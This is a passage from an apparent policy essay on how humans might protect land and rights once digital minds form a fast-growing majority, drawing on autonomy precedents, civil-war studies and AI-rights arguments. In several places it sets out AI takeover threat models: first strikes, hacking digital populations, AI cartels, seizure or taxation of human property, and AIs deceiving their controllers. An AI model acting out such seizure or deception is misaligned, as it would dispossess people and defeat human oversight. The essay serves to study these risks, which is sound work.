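A guarantor makes seizure less profitable by threatening a penalty. If *G* is 1,000 and a guarantor has a 50% chance of imposing a penalty of 500, the expected gain falls to 750 and the *b* required falls from 50 to 37.5. Lowering the required *b* to 5 would take an expected penalty of 900. Outside interest from Sweden and Austria helped Åland and South Tyrol, but Finland and Italy also had little to gain by taking their autonomy away. Acemoglu argues more generally that contracts need an outside enforcer,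 and there is none above the group that controls the state. If one digital government ruled the whole world, humans would have no outside guarantor to appeal to.

Rivalry among digital factions could give humans some value as allies. The economist Roger Myerson (2019) observes that a leader competing for power needs many supporters and must convince them that they will be rewarded. After beating his rivals, he may be tempted to ignore the people who helped him. Humans would have to hope that no faction ever won completely, or get their reward before they helped. Some digital owners might also defend human property because they feared losing their own.

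The majority could also win over the humans' allies with concessions. Britain's 1832 Reform Act gave many middle-class men the vote. According to a historian quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson, working people had campaigned alongside the middle class, but could do little about their own exclusion once the middle class was satisfied.

Rivalry between factions could also make humans' land less secure. By Acemoglu's reasoning, factions that may soon lose power have less reason to keep long-term agreements, and the industrial race Redwood Research describes would make all of them need land more urgently. Factions might also stop competing. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to make it easier for groups to coordinate, which could help them form cartels against everyone else.

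### Armed deterrence

Humans could try to deter an invasion by making the invader's likely losses too great. In Fearon's account, a small nation, such as the Finns or the Chechens, may fight a losing war against a much larger one to build a reputation for being hard to subdue. But he uses the example of two gunslingers to explain why threats of later revenge sometimes fail. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of revenge doesn't prevent this, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the victim would be dead.

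A big advantage for whoever strikes first can rule out a peaceful settlement. Suppose that humans would win a war 50% of the time if they attacked first, but only 10% of the time if the digital side did, and that a war would cost each side 15% of what was at stake. Humans would attack unless they had at least 35% of the stakes (50 − 15), and the digital side would attack if humans had more than 25% (10 + 15), so no division would keep both sides from attacking. Fearon doubts that such extreme cases are common, but he thinks a smaller advantage still reduces the range of divisions that both sides would accept.

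Digital warfare may make striking first more attractive. Bostrom and Shulman point out that killing a country's people destroys most of what it can produce, whereas an attacker who hacks a population of digital minds can keep the hardware running for its own benefit. One shared flaw might also expose many machines at once. The human territory would probably depend on computers for its defence, so it would have the same weakness.

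Weapons could lead to a war that humans would otherwise have avoided. In a reply to Redwood Research's estimates, Levin argues that humans would fight back against an AI takeover rather than die as a side effect of industrial growth. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Digital minds that cared about humans only slightly might spare a harmless population but destroy one that was shooting at them.

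A less provocative option is for humans to lower *G* by making the territory worthless to an invader, for example by preparing to flood its mines or wreck its power stations. This threatens nobody outside the territory, but it works only if the invader wants the mines and power stations more than the bare land. Bostrom and Shulman suggest going further and putting several groups in charge of any autonomous army from the beginning. The army would then be a shared institution, and humans would need enough control over it to stop the other groups from using it against them.

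### Majorities that want to keep the promise

The majority might also respect the territory because it wanted humans to do well. This wish would add to *b* even if humans produced nothing. A modest wish might be enough once the digital economy was far larger than the Earth.

Shulman and Bostrom would deliberately make most digital minds happy supporters of the arrangement that leaves humans their land. As a moral test, they ask what we would think of doing the same to children. Most people accept that parents try to pass on their values through education, but editing a child's genes to produce a particular loyalty would be much more controversial, even if it was safe. They note that it would help if the digital minds endorsed the arrangement, but minds designed to endorse it would do so whether or not it was fair.

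The wish would also have to survive each replacement of the minds that held it. Suppose new editions take over every month and each has a 99.9% chance of keeping the wish. After a century, or 1,200 replacements, the chance that it has survived is only 30%. If each edition has a 99.99% chance of keeping it, the chance of survival over the century is 89%. These figures assume that nobody corrects a failure. Older minds could test their successors before handing over, and would have a strong motive to do so if they cared about preserving the wish. They would then have to resist pressure to release a more productive edition that had failed the test.

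### Treaty bots

Humans might prefer to rely on a machine built only to enforce the agreement, such as the treaty bots Bostrom and Shulman describe, which are meant for parties that do not trust each other. These bots could judge matters that are hard to write into a contract, such as whether a new factory was doing unreasonable harm to the territory. Many of them would need at least human-level intelligence. Because software can be copied exactly, a bot's commitment need not weaken when new copies replace old ones, so digital minds could not escape the agreement by waiting for the bot to retire.

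The two sides could build the bot together and make sure that both understood it, unless one side could hide a flaw that the other could not find. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest that the less sophisticated side design the bot and the more sophisticated side inspect it. Humans would then not have to search a digital design for hidden tricks, but they would have to design a bot good enough for the job, which would become less likely as they grew weaker.

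This is an argument for building the bot early, while humans can still do most of the design. But an early bot would soon be out of date. If it needed upgrades to keep up with the minds it was policing, somebody would have to design and check each new version, and humans would be less able to do so each time. Forethought's nightwatchman has the same problem, because it has to remain stronger than everyone it watches.

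Digital inspectors could make inspection easier. Bostrom and Shulman imagine one that has full access to private computers, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories. Its code could be public so that all sides could check it. Humans could use such inspectors to look for a secret army without learning anything else about the digital side. But they would still have to know that the inspector was running the code they had read.

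A treaty bot also needs the means to stop violations, not only announce them. But if it has enough force to stop the majority, a mistake in its instructions could be disastrous for both sides. Bostrom and Shulman note that the same technology could enforce minority rights or a tyranny. They also advise against making too many permanent choices early, particularly ones that might remove the will to reverse them. Building a bot that humans could rely on forever would be such a choice.

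### An upheaval every five weeks

All these protections might have to work as fast as digital politics moves. If minds that think 1,000 times as fast as humans have one upheaval per century of their own experience, a person who lives 80 years will see 800 of them, about one every five weeks.

If the human territory had a 99% chance of surviving each upheaval, it would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of lasting 80 years. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the risk of losing the territory in each upheaval would have to be about 1 in 7,600. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require an "ultra-stable" peace and equally stable economic protections.

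Faster thinking could also make the majority less patient. In the first example, a majority that discounted each year by 5% needed a *b* of 5 to give up a G of 100. If it discounts each year of its own experience by 5%, it needs 5 units per experienced year, or 5,000 per calendar year.

Both calculations assume that political and economic life speeds up as much as thought does. Some of it probably would, since digital minds could argue, vote and fall out in minutes. But they could not build a factory or move an army 1,000 times as fast just by thinking faster. Developing seized land would also take calendar time, so an impatient majority would value it less. Redwood Research makes a similar point about AI takeovers, and adds that impatient AI systems might be more willing to accept a deal with humans. But digital minds that expected to live for thousands of experienced years could be more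 patient than we are.

If upheavals came every five weeks, a long waiting period would protect humans well. The constitution could say that no change to the territory's rights takes effect until two calendar years after the vote, and that any government may cancel the change in the meantime. A hostile government's decision would then have to survive about twenty upheavals. A waiting period would do nothing against a government that ignored the constitution, and it would help little if successive governments all wanted the same land.

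## How far do these precedents carry over to digital minds?

Kosovo and Hong Kong are well known partly because their autonomy failed, so famous cases may make autonomy look weaker than it is. Political scientists have tried to correct for this by comparing hundreds of groups. Their results are fairly encouraging, but most of the studies measure whether a minority went to war, which is not what humans would most want to know.

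### Autonomy and civil war

*Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Cederman, Hug and colleagues, 2015) studied politically active ethnic groups around the world from 1946 to 2009 and counted how often a group began an armed conflict with its government over territory. In the table, a group-year is one group observed for one year.

| Group's position | Group-years | New conflicts | Conflicts per 1,000 group-years |
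|---|---|---|---|
| No share of central power, no autonomy | 10,490 | 100 | 9.5 |
| Autonomy only | 5,073 | 23 | 4.5 |
| Share of central power and autonomy | 1,635 | 10 | 6.1 |
| Share of central power only | 6,291 | 3 | 0.5 |

Groups with both autonomy and a share of central power fought more than one might expect, probably because they tend to live in larger and more ethnically complex states. After adjusting for group size, national income and other differences, Cederman and colleagues found that autonomy alone cut the odds of a first conflict by about three-quarters. Among groups that had already fought the government, it cut the odds of another conflict by only 28%, which could be due to chance. A share of central power cut the odds of a first conflict by 86% and of another conflict by 79%. Cederman and colleagues conclude that autonomy granted after a war may be "too little, too late"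 unless the group also shares power at the centre. Humans should therefore settle the terms of their territory before any violence.

Taking autonomy away is dangerous. In the same study, groups that had lost autonomy within the past two years had about six times the odds of starting a conflict. Siroky and Cuffe (2015), in *Lost Autonomy, Nationalism and Separatism*, studied separatist movements rather than wars, using data on 324 groups in 100 countries between 1960 and 2000. Compared with autonomous groups, groups that had lost autonomy had nearly seven times the odds of a separatist movement, and groups that had never been autonomous had only about a quarter of the odds. Siroky and Cuffe argue that a group that loses autonomy gains a grievance but keeps the leaders and organisations it built. Germann and Sambanis (2021) also link lost autonomy to new separatist claims and, if the loss is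 recent, to violence.

These findings give a majority reason to hesitate before revoking a minority's autonomy, but only if the minority can fight back. If humans could do little damage to a digital economy, the threat of rebellion would not protect them.

*Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* (Gates, Graham and colleagues, 2016) is less favorable to autonomy. It compares three kinds of institutions. Inclusive ones give groups a part in joint decisions, dispersive ones divide authority among regions, and constraining ones, such as independent courts and civil liberties, limit what any government may do. In its results, only constraining institutions reduce civil war. A human chamber would be mainly inclusive and a human territory mainly dispersive, so this is evidence against relying on either alone.

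*Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint* (Strøm, Gates and colleagues, 2017) reports that constraining institutions are closely associated with electoral democracy and are comparatively rare in countries with current or recent civil conflicts. This is not conclusive evidence that these institutions prevent conflict, because peaceful countries may find it easier to have independent courts.

The measurements are also disputed. *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building* (Sambanis, 2020) notes that researchers have counted from 9 to 53 cases of power-sharing after civil wars. It also points out that the dataset behind the three types treats Cyprus from 1975 to 2010 as one of the best examples of inclusive power-sharing. The 1960 constitution was technically still in force, but the island had been divided since 1974 and Turkish Cypriots took no part in its recognised government. This gap between rules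 and practice matters because *Power Sharing* (Bormann, Cederman and colleagues, 2019) finds that formal rules prevent conflict mostly by getting politicians to share power in practice.

*The Wrong Place at the Wrong Time?* (Juon and Bochsler, 2023) examined all regime transitions from 1946 to 2017, the periods just after a country became democratic, stopped being democratic or gained independence. During these periods, groups with more autonomy were more likely to demand further powers, to win concessions and to turn to violence if they did not get them. A new government and an autonomous group know little about each other's strength and intentions, and the group may fear that the new rulers will abolish its autonomy. The danger was smaller when the group also had a place in the central government. If digital politics had an upheaval every few weeks, it would be in transition almost all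 the time, and these results would be a better guide than the averages.

*Territorial Autonomy and the Trade-Off between Civil and Communal Violence* (Juon 2024) covers all multi-ethnic countries from 1989 to 2019. It finds that groups in highly autonomous regions fight the central government less but fight one another more, especially if the central government represents them unequally. When Aceh in Indonesia won autonomy, for example, former rebels monopolised the provincial government, which the province's highland communities resented. Juon argues that a local minority with allies in the central government may even use violence to provoke it into intervening. A human territory that shut its digital residents out of power could give a central government run by digital minds a reason to intervene.

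### The selection problem

Governments often give autonomy to the groups they expect trouble from. Suppose 100 restless groups each have a 4% chance of rebelling in a given year, 100 calm groups each have a 1% chance, and autonomy halves either chance. If the government gives autonomy to 80 of the restless groups and 20 of the calm ones, the autonomous groups will start an average of 1.7 rebellions a year and the others 1.6. Autonomy will look slightly harmful even though it halves the risk for every group that gets it.

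Cederman and colleagues tried to get around this by using colonial history. Britain often ruled its colonies through local chiefs, while France centralised power. Large groups are therefore more likely to have autonomy in former British colonies than in former French ones, for reasons that have little to do with how rebellious they are today. When Cederman and colleagues used only this difference to estimate the effect of autonomy, the estimate became about six times as large. The link between colonial history and autonomy is fairly weak in their data, so this result is better evidence that simple comparisons underestimate the effect than it is of the size of the underestimate.

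Selection may make autonomy look better at protecting minority rights than it is. Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* models governments that decide whether to share power based on the threat of violence. If governments grant autonomy for the same reason, many autonomous groups are ones that governments already feared, and their autonomy may last because of that fear. Humans who no longer posed a threat could have the same institutions and find their rights less well protected.

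Few of these studies measure whether the minority kept its rights. Congress took the Kiowa's remaining land and Beijing ended most of Hong Kong's political freedom, both without a war. The conflict data that Cederman and colleagues use count fighting only if it kills at least 25 people in a year. By that measure, autonomy counts as a success even when a minority too weak to fight back loses it.

Mueller and Rauh estimate that comprehensive power-sharing agreements make violence 10% less frequent and 30% less intense, and argue that the agreements also strengthen the institutions that protect rights. *Inclusion, Recognition, and Inter-Group Comparisons*, which uses opinion surveys, argues that power-sharing eases minorities' grievances most when the constitution names the groups, but that minorities then resent having less than similar groups. Digital minorities might likewise resent that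 humans had a territory and they did not. The most useful study for humans would follow every autonomous region from its founding and record any powers it lost and when, whether or not anybody fought over them.

### Where humans would be weaker

The cases in which a group regained its status or autonomy are less reassuring if digital minds run much faster than humans. The Menominee regained their federal status 12 years after termination took effect, and South Tyrol waited 26 years for a statute that gave it real self-government. In both cases, the same activists could campaign throughout, and many of the original decision-makers were still there to reconsider. For minds running a thousand times faster than humans, 12 years would feel like 12,000. By then, the land might have changed hands many times, and those in power might not remember the promise made to humans.

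Rapid change also makes the rules harder to draft. Lecours argues in *Secessionism and Autonomy* that autonomy is more stable when the parties can keep adjusting it. Åland's experience supports this, since Finland has replaced its autonomy act twice with the islanders' consent. But humans would want to entrench their protections so that digital minds could not adjust them. One compromise is to entrench the result, such as a fixed share of land or income, and leave the methods open to negotiation.

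Nunavut is a poor model because its public government stays in Inuit hands only while few outsiders move there, and digital minds could outnumber humans by copying themselves. Humans would also have less leverage than black South Africans had under apartheid. Employers needed black workers, so their strikes in the 1970s and 1980s were costly and put pressure on the government to end apartheid. Digital minds could replace striking humans with copies within hours, so they would have less reason to listen to them. However, they would not need to keep humans on poor land as a supply of cheap labour, as South Africa did with the homelands.

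Native American self-determination would be a weaker precedent if the gap in ability between digital minds and humans kept widening. The tribes recovered partly by using the majority's institutions to win lawsuits, lobby Congress and set up businesses. Settlers had greater numbers and better weapons, but they were not more intelligent, so the tribes could learn how the system worked. If digital minds kept improving, humans would understand less of the system every year. They would need AI advisers, and they might be unable to tell whether those advisers were loyal. The leaders and organisations that Siroky and Cuffe think survive a loss of autonomy would also become less effective as the gap grew.

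Humans might have no equivalent of the neighbouring states that took an interest in Åland and South Tyrol. Siroky and Cuffe found that groups with outside support had over 20 times the odds of a separatist movement, though outsiders may prefer to back groups that are already organising. Isolation would have one advantage, because a digital government could not suspect humans of working for a foreign rival, as India suspects Kashmiris of doing. Emulations who remembered being human could partly take the place of a friendly neighbour.

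Finally, humans could not expect to regain their share of the population, so if they accepted a bad bargain, they could not wait for a later generation to outvote it. The US census counted about 240,000 Native Americans in 1900, and 9.7 million people identified as Native American or Alaska Native in 2020, many of whom also identified with another race. Black South Africans were always a majority, so they could outlast the homelands. Even if humans multiplied as fast as the Amish, they would need about 20 years to double, and a digital population that doubled every year would grow a millionfold in that time.

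### Where humans would be stronger

Calhoun argued that anyone with power will tend to abuse it, but he was writing about humans, and the historical cases all involve humans too. Nobody could make American settlers want less land, and parents cannot choose what their children will value, but engineers might be able to make digital minds that want little land or want humans to do well. Bostrom and Shulman would prefer to create minds whose wishes do not conflict strongly with those of the existing population. They also suggest saving copies of a digital mind's earlier states, which could see the effects of later changes and then approve or veto them.

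If this worked reliably, it would matter more than all the other differences, because it would remove the motive behind most of the losses in the historical cases. But humans could be steered too, as Moravec feared, and Bostrom and Shulman add that advanced neurotechnology could directly control what humans want. A digital majority might then get humans to agree enthusiastically to give up their land.

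The Black Hills are a less worrying precedent because digital minds could find most resources elsewhere. Settlers moved west because the land and gold were there, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that most resources, even within the solar system, are in space. This would help humans later, but not during the dangerous early years, when both sides would need the same land.

Humans could also write the first constitution. The people of Hong Kong could not, and Beijing gained much of its later power from clauses it had added to the Basic Law. A closer precedent is Zimbabwe, formerly Rhodesia, where a white minority negotiated protections before it gave up power. The constitution agreed in London in 1979 set aside 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house, mainly for whites, and protected them for seven years. It also restricted compulsory land purchases for ten years. Parliament abolished the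 seats in 1987, and from 2000 the government seized most of the white-owned commercial farms.

Humans could leave out the expiry dates, but they should still expect a new majority to revisit terms it considers unjust. Black Zimbabweans had good reason to do so, since colonial governments had taken much of the farmland at issue from them.

Starting as owners would let humans avoid one of the main problems of the homelands, where the government chose the land. Humans could pick a territory with water, minerals and borders they could defend. But their claim to the land would be harder to justify if they had become rich from the unpaid work of digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe compensation to AI systems that bring it great benefits, and to those it restricts for safety. Paying these debts early would give a later digital majority one less reason to reopen the question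 of who owns what.

### Colonised people, pensioners or a small state

The comparison with colonisation fits the early years best, when a fast-growing population wants land that others already hold. It fits less well in other respects, because humans would have created digital minds, which would not arrive from elsewhere with an army behind them. For some time, digital minds might also be the ones working without rights, on terms set by others.

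Moravec's comparison with retirement describes the economics better, since humans would live on what others produced. Workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves, and most have parents, but digital minds will never become elderly humans. The nearest equivalent to such a worker is an older mind that expects a newer edition to replace it.

A small state beside a large one may be the most useful comparison, because it shows that a heavily outnumbered group can survive. Liechtenstein has about 40,000 people and no army, and neighboring Switzerland has over 200 times as many people, yet Liechtenstein is one of the richest countries in the world per person. In the example of a digital electorate that doubles every year, digital minds would outnumber humans by less than that after ten years, at 128 to 1.

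Small states are safe partly because many other states want borders to stay where they are. Very few recognised states have disappeared through conquest since 1945. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months. Kuwait's oil helped attract that support, but so did its status as a recognised state. Kosovo and Kashmir did not have that status when they lost their autonomy. By this comparison, humans would be safer in a recognised state among several digital ones than in an autonomous region of a single digital state. They would lose that advantage if the digital states merged or agreed to divide the human one between them.

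## Would humans be safer inside institutions they share with digital minds?

A border marks where human property begins, which could make that property easier to single out. Some writers on AI would rather keep the property of humans and digital minds under the same law, so that nobody could take what humans own without damaging rules that digital minds also need.

### A law that everyone relies on

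*Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the idea that, at first glance, a stronger group should take someone's property whenever it is worth more than what the group would lose by taking it plus anything the owner would have produced with it. Its author came to think that law might protect humans better than this calculation implies. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi also counts how taking the property would affect everybody else.

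Assadi asks why the other 49 US states don't seize Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because other owners would wonder whether they were next. People stop working and investing when they expect to lose what they have. In his AXRP interview, he says Russian industrial output fell by 80% when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation after 1917.

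He would therefore let AI systems with lasting goals earn wages and own whatever a person can own. In his example, humans who live off their property share the world with weak, medium and strong types of AI. If the stronger types robbed the humans for being useless, the weak type would see that it too would be useless one day. It might then refuse to work or demand higher wages, which would hurt even AIs that never expected to become obsolete.

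This argument can hold even if humans produce nothing, but only if there are many AIs, new ones keep overtaking the old, and no group of them can act as one. Assadi puts the chance of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He expects AIs to own most property eventually in either case.

Robin Hanson made a similar argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have no skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbours who respect property, whatever else those neighbours value. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, reproduced in *Futurist Cinema*, he wrote that workers don't kill retirees and take their belongings because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system that workers also use, and because many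 workers have ties to retirees.

Hanson expects ems to retire too. In an MIT IDE interview, he says they would work for perhaps a century of their own experience, then retire at a slower speed. At a thousand times human speed, an em that started work on New Year's Day would retire in early February, so it would have a more pressing interest in the rights of retirees than a 25-year-old human has. However, Hanson also expects most ems to be copies that last only a few hours, and these would have no savings to protect because they wouldn't expect to retire.

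Hanson does worry that newcomers to a democracy could vote to overturn the law under which the existing residents prosper.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider an earlier period, when AIs are roughly as capable as people. In *AI rights for human safety* (2026), they point out that the law now treats an AI as its owner's property. The owner can delete it or change its goals, so an AI that wants something different has a reason to strike first. They represent the conflict with these payoffs:

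| | AIs leave humans alone | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AIs alone | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side gains by attacking, whether the other side keeps the peace (5,000 instead of 3,000) or attacks (1,000 instead of 0). So both attack and each ends up with 1,000, when each could have had 3,000. A contract not to fight would not help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it.

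Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Courts could then enforce small deals, such as a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their example, a deal is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. But an attack rules out further trade, and if the two sides keep trading instead, each has gained 5,001 after 1,667 deals.

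They say that if the two sides care less about the future, they will simply need more deals. This is not always true, because even an endless series of deals can have a present value below 5,000. If both sides discount the future by 5% a year, one deal a day has a total present value of about 21,000, but one a week is worth only about 3,000. Reaching 5,000 takes at least 86 deals a year.

Both sides must also expect trade to continue indefinitely. If they knew which deal would be the last, each would plan to attack then, so each would want to attack just before the other did. The same reasoning applies to every earlier deal, so peace would collapse from the start.

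Even when trade is worth more than conquest, humans and AIs should each attack if they are sure that the other side will. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think that a public grant of rights would help because it would show AIs that humans intend to trade.

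They cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but neither group in these cases could replace its trading partners with copies of itself, as digital minds might.

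Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument fails if humans have nothing left to sell. Whether that happens depends partly on which resource is scarce. If AIs were short of chips, they might pay people to maintain servers, since people don't need chips to live. If they were short of energy, they would do the work themselves and want the energy people need to live.

They also explain why a bare right not to be deleted would do little to prevent conflict. It benefits AIs only at humans' expense, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it. The same doubt applies to a pension or a reserve for humans who produce nothing, since whoever provides it gets nothing in return.

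The two arguments for shared property law apply to different futures. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player, and think this may be true of the first human-level AI and its copies. If so, Assadi's argument fails, because a single player has no reason to fear being robbed next. If there are many rival AIs and human work is worthless, Assadi's argument could still work, but Salib and Goldstein's would not.

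Humans and digital minds could share property law without sharing an electorate. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on votes for AIs. They observe that foreign companies and non-citizens own property fairly securely without political rights, since a government that taxed them to ruin would lose the benefit of their business. They would also deny AIs an unrestricted right to copy themselves. This arrangement would spare humans the problem of a doubling electorate, but digital minds would live under laws they had no part in making. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) thinks that AIs under human control will have reasons to deceive us, and proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" that both sides would have rational grounds to accept.

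### A majority made to agree

The supermajority of contented digital supporters that Shulman and Bostrom propose would share institutions with humans because its makers had designed its members to want to. Those members could also have desires that take few resources to satisfy, as in Shulman and Bostrom's example of a mind that wants someone to press a particular red button at least once. Such a voter would have little use for farmland, but it might not care about the people who farm it, so its makers would also have to design it to support humans.

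The supporters would also need to remain a majority. If they started with 90% of the digital vote and doubled in number every year, while the other digital minds doubled every six months, the others would overtake them in a little over three years and reach two-thirds of the digital vote a year later. Minds that respect limits on copying or land use may well multiply more slowly than minds that don't.

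Humans would therefore have to control which voters anyone could manufacture, not only design the first ones well.

### Losing under the same law

Sceptics reply to Assadi that AIs could respect one another's property and still exclude humans, just as people enforce land titles among themselves but grant none to deer. Assadi answers that we don't trade with most animals because they can't understand an offer, whereas humans can. He adds that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though the man may never understand how Amazon works.

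Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, objected that people don't stop killing pigs in order to set a good example for future AIs. Assadi replied that pigs have never taken part in a system of mutual restraint. He added that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know from the start that stronger AIs are coming.

But people can lose their property under a legal system they share with their neighbours. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, to leave the West Coast for camps. Many had to sell farms and shops for a fraction of their value. Other Americans kept buying land and starting businesses because they could see that the government was selecting people by ancestry and that they themselves were safe. Digital minds could single out biological humans at least as clearly.

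Economic damage may not stop a seizure of property. Zimbabwe's economy shrank by more than a third in the years after the government began taking white-owned farms, which supports Assadi's view of the damage, but the government kept taking them. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 100 such AIs deciding independently, the chance that at least one would try is 39%. Assadi agrees that this is somewhat concerning, but thinks other AIs might stop the thief to protect the system.

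A digital electorate could also tax humans off their land without stealing it. By the earlier figures, solar panels could produce over 60 times as much energy as wheat on the same land. If both kinds of energy sold for similar prices per kWh, a yearly tax of 2% of the electricity's value would be more than the farmer's entire harvest was worth. A solar firm could easily pay it. The farmer could lease the field to the firm and live on the rent, but would have to move.

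The tax might alarm digital investors less than a seizure would, because it would apply to every owner. Defenders of shared property law reply that digital minds would still have a reason to oppose the tax, since any majority could use one like it against the next minority. I don't put much weight on this reply, because governments already tax different assets at very different rates without frightening everyone else.

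*Seek Peace, Not Values*, another of Hanson's posts, argues that modest savings and secure property rights could let many of our descendants survive beside richer neighbours. Those rights would have to protect owners from high taxes as well as theft. California offers a partial model. Since 1978 it has capped increases in a property's taxable value at 2% a year until the owner sells, so longtime owners can stay in neighbourhoods that have become very expensive. A constitution could similarly tax human land at its value as farmland, but this would protect humans only if digital voters kept the clause intact.

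*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower loss of human influence that requires neither a seizure of power nor a hostile AI. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in those roles, the need for them disappears and their votes and purchases count for less. Losing influence in one area worsens the losses in others, since whoever controls the economy can also influence politics and culture.

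This is a serious objection to relying on shared institutions alone. Humans could keep all their legal rights while parliament came to depend on digital firms for revenue, research and staff. A human territory would lose influence over its neighbours in the same way, but its own government would still answer to human voters and could choose to keep relying on human officials and taxpayers.

### Guaranteed seats or votes from both sides

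Political scientists similarly disagree about how ethnic groups should share a state. Arend Lijphart recommends guarantees for each group: a place in the governing coalition, a proportional share of seats and public jobs, a veto on vital matters, and control of its own affairs. Donald Horowitz objects that guaranteed shares reward leaders who appeal only to their own group. He prefers election rules that make politicians seek votes from other groups.

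Nigeria tried such a rule in 1979. To win the presidency, a candidate needed the most votes nationally and at least a quarter of the votes in two-thirds of the 19 states. Shehu Shagari reached a quarter in only 12 states, short of the 12.67 that two-thirds required, but the Supreme Court still let him take office.

Ordinary competition for votes would do little for humans once they were under 1% of the electorate. A rule like Nigeria's could help by requiring every head of government to win a quarter of the human vote, counted separately. Digital candidates would then have to offer humans something, however many digital voters there were. Unlike a chamber with a veto, this rule would not let a few stubborn human politicians block everyone. But a very persuasive candidate might win that quarter without offering much.

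Fiji's experience shows that election rules cannot make the losing side accept the result. In 1997 it adopted a system partly inspired by Horowitz's ideas, in which voters ranked candidates and parties could gain from the other ethnic group's second choices. A coalition led by Mahendra Chaudhry, an Indo-Fijian, won in 1999. Armed indigenous nationalists took him hostage a year later, and he lost power.

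New Zealand reserves seats for Māori, its indigenous people, in a parliament that everyone shares. It created four in 1867, when the Māori population would have justified about 15, and kept the number at four until the 1990s. The number now depends partly on how many Māori choose to vote in these seats instead of the general ones. There have been seven since 2002. The members who hold them vote on the same laws as other members and have no veto.

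In 1986 a royal commission in New Zealand objected to separate Māori seats much as Horowitz does. It thought the seats had let the main parties neglect Māori voters, and recommended abolishing them if the country adopted proportional representation. Many Māori wanted to keep the seats, and Parliament kept them.

The seats proved useful after 2004, when Parliament passed a law that stopped Māori tribes from asking the courts to recognise their ownership of the foreshore and seabed. Tariana Turia, a Māori minister, resigned in protest and helped found the Māori Party, which won four of the seven Māori seats in 2005 and five in 2008. The National Party had planned to abolish the seats eventually, but it wanted the Māori Party's support in government and promised not to abolish them without Māori consent. In 2011 the National-led government replaced the 2004 law and let tribes go to court again.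 In 2025 a later government made such claims harder to prove.

Parliament can still abolish the Māori seats by a simple majority. They have survived because Māori voters matter to enough politicians, and humans would find it harder to gain that influence. If a 120-seat parliament allocated seats by population, humans in the earlier example would have seven seats in year 7 and one by year 10. A fixed share of seats would prevent this decline, but digital minds would object to the unequal votes, as they would with a human chamber.

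### Inside or behind a border

Federal units and territories have clear borders, which make some violations easy for everyone to notice. Inside a shared state, humans might instead face many small changes to taxes, benefits and court procedures, none of them bad enough to unite people against it.

Humans in a territory would also keep more of their skills. In a shared civil service that hired on merit, digital applicants would soon win almost every post. After a generation, perhaps no human would know how to run a power grid or conduct a trial. A territory could reserve those jobs for humans and accept slower service. It would then have humans who could govern if relations with the digital majority broke down.

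A separate population is easier to attack. Humans who lived among data centres and owned shares in the same companies as digital minds would be hard to bomb or blockade without harming digital minds too. Assadi guesses that AIs would be more likely to seize human property if a powerful and sharply separate AI society suddenly met a human one. He thinks gradual mixing would create many alliances that include both humans and AIs. His closest historical example of total dispossession is Tasmania, where British settlers met people who had been isolated for about 10,000 years and shared no legal system with them.

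The Tasmanian comparison is a better argument against isolation than against self-government. Tasmanians had no shared law or trade with the settlers beforehand, whereas a human territory could have both with digital minds.

Separation also gives humans less say over outside decisions that affect them. Norway stayed out of the European Union but adopts many of its market rules in return for market access, and has no vote on them. A human territory might likewise have to live with the digital majority's decisions about waste heat or weapons. The evidence that sharing central power prevents civil war better than autonomy alone also counts against leaving the common parliament, though humans might be too weak to start such a war.

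### Combining the two

Humans could have their own territory and still share property law, courts and a parliament with digital minds, much as Greenland shares Denmark's parliament. Digital firms that leased land from the territory under the same law that protected their property elsewhere would lose money if anyone seized the territory.

The combination would work best against threats that affect only one of the two protections:

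| Threat | Common property law | Human territory |
|---|---|---|
| Digital voters raise taxes on land | Weak, since the tax applies to every owner | Strong, if only the territory can tax its land |
| Digital forces blockade the territory | Humans still own assets elsewhere | Weak, without stores of food and power |
| The territory's leaders waste its money | People keep what they own individually | Weak, as in Nauru |
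| Digital minds stop recognising human titles | Fails | Depends on defence and guarantors |
| One AI can run the world alone | Fails | Fails |

Assadi says property rights are not much of a solution to the last threat. He sees a 5–10% chance of an "intelligence explosion," in which AI software rapidly improves itself. Such an explosion could produce an AI of that kind.

Two protections help less when one event can destroy both, as is also true of a federation's overlapping safeguards. If each had a 10% chance of failing and half of that risk came from such an event, both would fail about 5.3% of the time, compared with 1% if the failures were independent.

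Humans could lower that figure by using different suppliers, rather than one digital company, for the land registry, the courts' software and the territory's air defences, and by keeping a paper copy of the registry. Both measures would cost fairly little.
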